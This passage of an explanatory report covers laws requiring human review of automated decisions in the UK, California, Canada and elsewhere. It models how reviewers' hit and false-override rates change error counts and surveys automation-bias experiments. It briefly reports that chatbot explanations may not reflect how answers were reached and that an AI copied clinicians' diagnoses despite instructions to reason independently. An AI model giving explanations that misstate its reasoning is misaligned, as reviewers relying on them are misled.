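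Under this test, the warehouse manager who signs at once has taken a solely automated decision. The manager who checks only the scanner log is harder to classify, because she has considered some evidence but has not asked whether dismissal was appropriate, which the ICO's wording suggests she should. The ICO's findings show that a written instruction to review every case is poor evidence that anyone did so. They come from the employers the ICO engaged with, so they do not show how common token review is across the economy.

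The ICO consulted on its detailed guidance on the new articles until 29 May 2026 and planned to publish a final version in the summer. Organisations should check for that version before relying on the draft. A statutory code of practice will carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) described the code as still forthcoming in November, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicted that it would not take effect before 2027.

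Public bodies should look beyond Article 22A. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that other rules require human review and transparency for many decisions the article does not cover.

### What Parliament's human rights committee wants

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, calls for stronger UK GDPR rules and says that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the committee also wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal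 capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

Requiring independence would add something to the ICO's test, because a competent manager with full authority may still see only what the system shows her, like the loan officer. The warehouse would probably have to give her another source of information, such as the supervisor's account, to satisfy the committee.

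Ministers could make part of this change without a new Act. Article 22D lets them specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. The committee recommended using these powers, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But a government could also use them to declare that a fairly minimal check is enough.

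The ICO told the committee that it did not consider the privacy problems insurmountable under existing law. But Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, said in evidence reported by Computer Weekly that the 2025 Act had "decimated" protection against automated decisions. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments. The committee's standard is for now a recommendation, though a cautious organisation could adopt it at little legal risk.

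### California requires corroboration before a dismissal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 947* (2026), says that an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. (The site's own summary suggests that a worker's consent would lift the restrictions, but the statute contains no such exception.)

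The ban on sole reliance would be weak by itself, because an employer could have a manager sign the decision and argue that the manager had contributed to it. A signature does less to satisfy the duty to corroborate, because somebody can ask what evidence the manager used. The statute's examples of evidence include managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews.

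But the law also accepts data that the system collected or used. The warehouse manager could open the scanner log, confirm that the idle minutes are there, and treat the recommendation as corroborated. This check would catch an arithmetical error or a log that belonged to another worker, but it would not show that the worker had spent the afternoon unloading lorries. An employer that wants to find such mistakes must ask for evidence from outside the system, which the law allows but does not require.

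Earlier drafts were stricter. The version before the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee in April 2026 required the review whenever a system was used to assist a decision. The June version, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed, still required the reviewer to investigate independently. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' own right to sue, and required a description of the worker's data from the past 12 months instead of a copy. They dropped "deactivation", the closing of a platform worker's account, from the main duties too. SB 947 may therefore not help a driver like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam if California law treats him as an independent contractor.

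The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. That is a small sum for a large employer, and the burden of proof may matter more. Once a claimant or authority shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The statute doesn't expressly require a record of the review, but an employer without one would struggle to prove its case, so it has good reason to log what the reviewer read and concluded. The statute also doesn't define "primarily", and employers have a reason to describe the system as one factor among several. Authorities will have to test such claims against what managers did.

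When the dismissed worker learns of the decision, the employer must give her a separate written notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of her data, but SB 947 gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered. If the description mentions three shifts of idle time, she will understand what went wrong, but the employer can still refuse to hear her explanation. Some workers will not have even these rights, because a union agreement can waive the law if it contains its own protection from algorithmic management.

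### California's privacy rules and other American duties

SB 947 leaves in place the state privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which the California Privacy Protection Agency completed in 2025. They cover larger businesses and a wider range of decisions, including lending, housing, education, health care and hiring as well as dismissal. Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

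These regulations apply where technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which they define as using the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A manager who looked only at the scanner log would probably fall short, even though she might satisfy SB 947. Her employer would then have to give notice before using the system. It would also generally have to let workers opt out, unless it offered an appeal to a human who could overturn the decision.

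Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about things such as jobs, loans and housing, so having a person sign off did not exempt a system. People who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate its content, so a designer should check the duties in the current statute rather than in a summary of the 2024 text.

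US federal agencies follow a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies where an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, and requires human oversight, trained operators and, where appropriate, timely human review for those affected. It does not bind private companies, and agencies can grant waivers. Some states have added duties for their own offices. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among those building frameworks that include human review.

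### Canada makes the duty depend on the harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019 and has since revised, covers systems that assist or replace the judgment of federal officials. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official review the system's output before a decision is sent. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system to one of four levels based on how serious and lasting its effects could be.

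The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, where effects are limited and reversible. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse, people must be involved during the process and a human must make the final decision. Other duties, such as getting outside review of the system and explaining its results, become stricter at higher levels. At every level, the department must tell people how they can challenge a decision.

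This arrangement puts reviewers where mistakes do the most harm and avoids requiring human approval in trivial cases. But it depends on each department answering the assessment questions honestly about its own system. The requirement that a human make the final decision also doesn't specify how much that person must check. A hurried official at level IV could approve a recommendation as mechanically as the hiring manager rejected her red candidates. The directive is an administrative instrument for the federal government, so Canadian banks and private employers have to look to other laws.

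### Rights that begin with a refusal or a request

In China, South Korea and Brazil, it is up to the person affected by a decision to start the review. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article does not specify what the person who takes over must examine.

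South Korea has had a similar right to refuse automated decisions since March 2024. After a valid refusal, the organisation must normally stop applying the decision or have a person process it again. The right to refuse does not apply when the decision is based on consent, a law or a contract, although people can still ask for an explanation. Separately, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, so designers of these systems may need to include a human reviewer even if nobody objects.

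Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to request review of solely automated decisions. The 2018 text required review by a natural person, but the government removed those words, and in 2019 the president vetoed an attempt to restore the requirement. A company could now arguably meet a request for review by running the case through another program. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would strengthen human review, and designers should check its progress in the Chamber of Deputies.

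## Estimating how many errors a reviewer will catch

None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer has to catch. People who add a review step often assume that it can only help, but a reviewer who is free to correct a wrong output is also free to spoil a right one. Three numbers give a first estimate of which effect will be larger:

- *e*, the system's error rate
- *h*, the hit rate, meaning the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct
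- *f*, the false override rate, meaning the share of its right outputs that reviewers wrongly change

After review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. The first term is the errors reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce.

### A review that adds errors

Suppose the bank's system decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong, or 50. The loan officers correct 40% of these errors, or 20, and leave 30. They also change 3% of the 950 correct decisions, making 28.5 of them wrong. The bank ends up with 58.5 wrong decisions instead of 50, after paying for 200 hours of review at twelve minutes a file.

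An officer who leaves 97 of every 100 right outputs alone can still add more errors than they remove, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Review reduces the number of errors only if the ratio of the hit rate to the false override rate, *h*/*f*, is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which here is 19. Officers with a false override rate of 3% would therefore have to catch more than 57% of the errors, while officers with a hit rate of 40% could wrongly override no more than about 2.1% of the right outputs.

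The next table keeps the officers' rates at 40% and 3% and changes only the system.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Hit rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 35.7 | Out of reach |
| 5% | 50 | 58.5 | 57% |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 27% |
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 12% |

These officers help only if the system is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, even an officer who caught every error would do more harm than good, because for every 1,000 cases she would fix ten wrong outputs but spoil almost 30 right ones. Bainbridge's point about reliable systems therefore holds even if reviewers never get tired or lose their skills.

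The override rate can mislead a manager. The officers changed 4.85% of the outputs. A manager who knows that the system errs 5% of the time might conclude that the officers caught nearly all the errors, but almost six in ten of their overrides replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

The bank may end up with fewer errors by reviewing fewer applications. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are among 200 borderline applications, and the officers review only those. At the same rates, they correct 16 errors and wrongly change 4.8 correct outputs, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to 38.8. That is probably a little optimistic, since borderline cases are harder for people too, but reviewing only these cases still helps whenever the bank can tell in advance where its system is weak.

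### When one kind of error is worse

Errors seldom do equal harm, but counting them treats them as if they did. Let *a* be the harm from a system error that goes uncorrected and *b* the harm from a correct output that a reviewer makes wrong. Review is worthwhile if *e* × *h* × *a* exceeds (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b* by enough to justify the reviewers' time and the delay.

Suppose a benefits office's system proposes to stop 1,000 payments, with the same three rates as the bank. Wrongly stopping a payment may leave a family without rent money, while wrongly continuing one for another month costs the office a sum it can perhaps recover. If the office counts a wrongful stop as 5 units of harm and a wrongful payment as 1, the 50 wrongful stops total 250 units without review. Review leaves 30 wrongful stops and adds an expected 28.5 wrongful payments, for a total of 178.5 units (30 × 5 + 28.5). The review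 is worth having although it increases the number of mistakes, as long as a wrongful stop is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment. With the weights reversed, the same review would raise the harm from 50 units to 172.5.

A system that both approves and refuses requires two calculations, one for wrong approvals and one for wrong refusals. These errors have different consequences and affect different people, and the system and the reviewer are each likely to be better at spotting one than the other.

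In experiments, *h* and *f* vary a great deal with the task and with what the system shows. The weak point of this method is that it makes them look like fixed properties of a reviewer.

### Radiologists, knee scans and a chatbot

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

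| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the hit rate, and 100% minus the middle column is the false override rate. With the experiment's error rate of 30%, the formula gives error rates after review of about 38% for the inexperienced group, 36% for the middle group and 29% for the very experienced group. Only the very experienced radiologists improved on the sham system, by about one percentage point.

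The false override rates of nearly 20% are probably too high for this purpose, because radiologists can disagree by one step on a graded scale without treating the patient differently. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not have the radiologists read without the AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate anyway, which could explain part of the gap between the two columns. But difficult images alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers.

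A crossover experiment on knee injuries provides the missing comparison. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined the same 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament twice, once with a real AI system and once without, at least two weeks apart. They were right 87.2% of the time alone and 96.4% with the system. The system's own answers were right in about 91% of the readings, so clinicians using the system were more accurate than either alone. When the system was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right answer 67% of the time, and when it was right, they gave a wrong answer only about 0.7% of the time. At these rates, the bank's 50 errors would fall to about 23.

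Even so, the system misled people. On the scans it got wrong, the same clinicians were right 77% of the time when they read alone and ten points less often when they saw its answer. In 45.5% of all remaining mistakes, a wrong suggestion had turned a clinician's right answer into a wrong one. Specialists had fewer than two such cases each, and clinicians from outside the specialty had more than four. The researchers interviewed 20 of the participants afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they rely too much on the system should expect them to say no.

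Several features may explain why these clinicians did so much better than the radiologists. They had the patient's history as well as the image, the system displayed its confidence level, and the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. The system's errors were also genuine, which may make them easier to recognise than errors planted by a researcher. However, the clinicians answered one narrow question 200 times in a row, and two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

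Training does not fully protect reviewers from errors in AI advice. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those given unaltered advice. They also scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, on a broader measure of the quality of their reasoning.

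The 76.1% is an average over good and bad advice. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they would have got only about 62% of the altered ones right. Some of those correct answers may have come from people who never saw the bad advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

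### The same reviewer, a different hit rate

The kind of error a system makes matters as much as how often it makes errors. A missed finding is harder for a reviewer to catch than a false alarm, because the system hasn't pointed her to a particular spot that she can check. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI. An organisation that tests its reviewers only on false alarms will not detect this second form of automation bias.

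False alarms seem to mislead experienced people less. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine radiologists read brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false. For the scans with false findings, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Nine radiologists are too few to establish that experience removes the effect, and in the mammography experiment it clearly didn't.

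Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when correcting one takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to mark a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one, and this second group accepted more wrong figures. Many offices unintentionally create the same imbalance, for example by requiring a written justification for an override but not for an approval. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic traits such as age and sex did, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants checked only ten quick items on an online platform, and the bonuses were presumably small compared with what an employee's career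 has at stake, so the finding about effort is probably safer to apply to offices than the one about bonuses.

### Which errors reviewers leave in place

A hit rate is an average, and reviewers may correct errors that affect one group while leaving those that affect another. To test whether oversight prevents discrimination, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were about equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. This is unsurprising, since each participant saw one candidate or applicant at a time and had no aggregate figures.

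Reviewers also have prejudices. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, with 904 participants, but not in the third, with 1,345 civil servants. They suspected that the civil servants were unusually alert to discrimination because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just exposed an algorithm's role in wrongly singling out families. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the experiment without officials, although people sometimes cite this work as proof that officials adhere selectively.

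None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. Sánchez describes a similar result among physicians. Bad advice reduced their accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a colleague. If that is right, replacing the software with a human adviser would not solve the problem, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's opinion may be as easy to mislead as the first.

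An older experiment, run by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, showed both difficulties. Online participants predicted how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend or miss a court date, some with a computed risk score and some without. Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the score alone. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were not judges and knew much less about each case than a judge would, but few people had asked before then whether someone who is free to disregard a score makes better decisions than they would by following it.

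### What 106 experiments have in common

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. The paper reports each difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

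People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23). The first figure is relevant to an office that decides everything by hand and is considering giving its staff a system. An office that already has a system and wants to know whether a reviewer will make its decisions more accurate needs a comparison with the system alone. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

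One research team in the sample used the same set-up for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is close to guessing when she overrides the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since random overrides spoil right outputs about as readily as they fix wrong ones. It also somewhat supports Bainbridge's objection to having people check a machine that outperforms them. The knee scans are an exception, because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians on average, yet the combination beat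 both.

Sánchez reports a trial of diagnostic reasoning with the opposite result. Fifty physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Results differed widely from the average between experiments, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Many experiments used online workers or students, and many of the AI systems were weak by present standards. Better systems would outperform the reviewer on more tasks, which is the unfavourable case for review. However, most of the experiments gave the person the same information as the AI, so they are weak evidence about an officer who can telephone the applicant.

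### Whether reviewers could learn

Participants in these experiments had little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the experimental designs in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, and participants got no practice and weren't told which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

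The researchers then compared the results with and without feedback. Positive values mean that the combination beat the better of the two alone.

| Condition | Hedges' *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All results with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

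Explanations were associated with gains only in experiments where participants also received feedback. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Plausibly, explanations help people who have learned from feedback which kinds accompany wrong answers, and merely sound persuasive to everyone else. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall effect of explanations, possibly because most of their results on explanations came from experiments without feedback.

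Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their reply is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that mattered. The most favourable figure is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. This evidence doesn't justify promising a particular improvement, but telling reviewers how their decisions turned out is often easy and could bring a large gain.

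Some offices cannot provide that feedback. A loan officer can find out which of the borrowers she approved later defaulted, but she cannot learn from experience which refusals were wrong, because she never finds out whether those applicants would have repaid. A bank could partly fill this gap by having someone thoroughly investigate a sample of refused applications and show her the results.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

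People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, even if it is just as visible. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe later helped test the effect on radiologists by slipping 50 cancer cases into the normal work of a breast screening clinic. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer.

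Searchers seem to give up on each picture sooner, because they have learned that there is probably nothing to find, and to demand more evidence before they report something. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms as well as hits. In the review formula, *h* and *f* may therefore both fall as the system improves, so the first table in this section, where they are constant, is only a rough guide. An officer who sees one wrong output in a hundred may spoil fewer than 3% of the right ones, but she will probably also catch fewer than 40% of the wrong ones.

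This makes it risky to apply a hit rate from an experiment with many errors to a workplace with few. Reader studies often include a higher proportion of the cases being studied, because otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of images to see a handful of cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), which examines this problem, used one cancer for every healthy examination. In ordinary screening, radiologists find five or six cancers per thousand women.

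### From the laboratory to the office

The experiments show that trained, well-meaning people often accept wrong outputs that they would have recognised as wrong on their own. They also suggest that the least experienced people are usually most at risk. They can't be used to calculate what share of errors the reviewers in a particular office will catch. Sánchez gives the reasons for the mammography experiment: the system was a sham, its suggestions were wrong far more often than they would be in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result.

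It isn't clear whether laboratory figures overstate or understate how many errors reviewers catch at work. A participant who notices that three suggestions in ten are wrong may become suspicious and catch more errors than she would at work. But she also has less reason to make an effort than a doctor whose patient may die, and she has no colleague to ask. Workload could matter more than any of these factors, and few experiments reproduce the workload of a reviewer who still has sixty files open on a Friday afternoon.

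Field trials avoid some of these problems. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, more than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and gave false alarms to the same share of healthy women. Their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that the radiologists with AI did not miss more cases. So although these radiologists were presumably as prone to automation bias as everybody else, it did not cancel the benefit of the system. However, the trial compared two complete ways of working, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected, or whether the AI alone would have done as well.

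The published rates lead to opposite conclusions about whether review would help a bank with a 5% error rate. At the rates from the knee scans, its errors would fall from 50 per 1,000 applications to about 23. At the rates of the very experienced mammogram readers, they would rise to about 195, mostly because of false overrides, which may reflect the grading scale more than bad judgment. A designer can still use this range before launch by working out what rates the reviewers would need and checking whether anyone has observed such rates on a comparable task. If no one has, it is better to redesign the review. If the rates needed are within the range, the bank has to measure its own officers, on its own files, at their normal pace of work.

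## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

Before the bank can measure its officers, it has to build the screen they work on, which will affect the result. The designer decides when the officer sees the system's answer, what else she sees, how much effort it takes to agree or disagree, and what she is told to do. Which applications she reviews is a separate choice.

### Who answers first

Most systems show the recommendation first, because checking an answer takes less time than working one out. This risks anchoring, the pull towards the first answer one sees. An officer who has just read "31%" starts from that figure and may not move far from it.

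The obvious alternative is to make her record her own estimate before she sees the system's. This takes as long as deciding without a system, and it doesn't remove the pull. In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an assessment alone, then saw an AI recommendation and answered again. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of the whole distance:

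weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. In a statistical model of the final answers, the experts' own assessments counted for more than the AI's (0.57 versus 0.41), but under time pressure the two were almost equal (0.50 versus 0.48).

Suppose the loan officer reads the file, puts the risk of default at 11%, then sees the system's estimate of 31% and moves halfway, to 21%. That is just over the bank's limit of 20%, so she refuses the loan. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are about equally good and err for different reasons, but it is a mistake if she has just phoned the applicant and knows that the debt belongs to someone else. Her first answers are worth recording either way, because they let the bank see how often she changes a right answer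 to a wrong one.

It is hard to predict what a reviewer will do when her first estimate is far from the algorithm's. According to research summarised in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, but clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

Advice can also come too late to be useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physician had formed a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Timing probably matters most where the reviewer has to think of the answer, as in diagnosis, and less where there are only two answers to choose from, as for a loan officer.

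The bank could also have the officer and the system decide separately and compare their answers afterwards. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 applications, the officer working alone is wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong in 5 cases, and they disagree in 140, of which the system is right in 95 and the officer in 45. Always siding with the system would leave the bank with its original 50 errors, so whoever settles the disagreements has to be right more than about 68% of the time (95 out of 140) for the extra reading to reduce errors. Someone who can make phone calls may well manage that, but the bank has to pay for 1,000 full readings and 140 investigations. The calculation also holds only if the officer and the system don't rely on the same false record. The other woman's debt could mislead both, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

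Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a related design with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The clinician and an AI system each assessed the case, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Everett and colleagues report that clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% with their usual resources. Both orders helped, but the three-point difference between them is probably too small, in a trial of this size, to show which is better.

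However, the AI's readings were not always independent. Despite instructions to reason independently, its output matched all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, against 3% when it answered first. These figures come from a sample of 58 cases described in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. A designer who wants two independent readings therefore has to keep the reviewer's answer out of the system's input.

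### What to show beside the recommendation

An explanation should help if it gives the reviewer something to check. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw an answer from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

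| Format | Gain in accuracy over working alone (95% interval) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists who accepted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 31% |
| List of five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% (first item) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The last column covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's mistakes, but this column gives little support for that. Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses just as often when they came with almost no explanation, and the 30% figure is based on only four wrong answers. GPT-4 was also right more often in the step-by-step format. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant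 in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

The list result is more useful to designers. Radiologists shown five options accepted the first one in most of the cases where it was wrong, even though the format looks careful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete even when it isn't, so people stop looking for answers that aren't on it. The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so no format achieved synergy.

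Advice can steer people without recommending anything. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of the AI only listed options to avoid. When it wrongly listed good treatment plans, those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1% of participants' choices.

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that participants picked up the faulty reasoning and did worse at the task afterwards. This is a particular worry with chatbots, because the explanation they give may not match how they reached the answer. The experiment's result also fits Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations were associated with gains only where people learned the right answers.

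A system can also show the reviewer arguments for both answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave online participants hard questions and a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. Participants who first read its arguments for both answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but no better overall. A benefits office might still want this if it cares more about catching wrongful stops than about overall accuracy.

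Some designers explain the system's general record instead of the individual case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to grant or refuse parole based on short profiles. Each decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a simulated AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 26.6 points when participants decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation, and 11.1 with the recommendation and chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer.

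However, chance alone produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who is right 60% of the time (roughly the participants' average) whatever the candidate's ethnicity would still have an expected gap of about 28 points with four candidates from each group, about 20 with eight, and about 14 with sixteen. The reported gaps are all slightly smaller than these, so they are no evidence that the chart helped. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the effect of the unequal numbers insignificant, but giving every condition the same number of cases would have been a better test.

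The chart did not significantly change overall accuracy or how often participants agreed with the AI, and participants rated the system harder to use with it. Daish and colleagues report that more refusals were correct with the chart (63%, against 45% without the AI). But half the candidates had reoffended, so participants' 60% accuracy without the AI implies that more than half of all their refusals were correct. The 45% probably comes from averaging over people who each refused only a few candidates. Even with a better chart, a reviewer would be unsure what to do about a general bias when deciding a particular case, so the chart is more useful to someone who can have the model fixed.

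A confidence figure takes less time to read. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which displaying a model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust it. For this to work, about nine in ten of the outputs marked "90%" have to be right. Even then, the figure reflects only the data the system has. The bank's system could be very confident about the woman with the van, because an unpaid debt is usually a bad sign.

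A note about known weaknesses can help with such cases. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, found a benefit in work where an operator controls a changing process. Reviewing loan files is a very different task, but the idea seems easy to transfer. A note such as "The system cannot tell apart people with the same name and date of birth" gives the officer something specific to check, unlike a general warning that the system can make mistakes. The bank could find such weaknesses by sorting past mistakes by type of case. It should show each note only on the files it concerns, or officers will learn to skip the notes.

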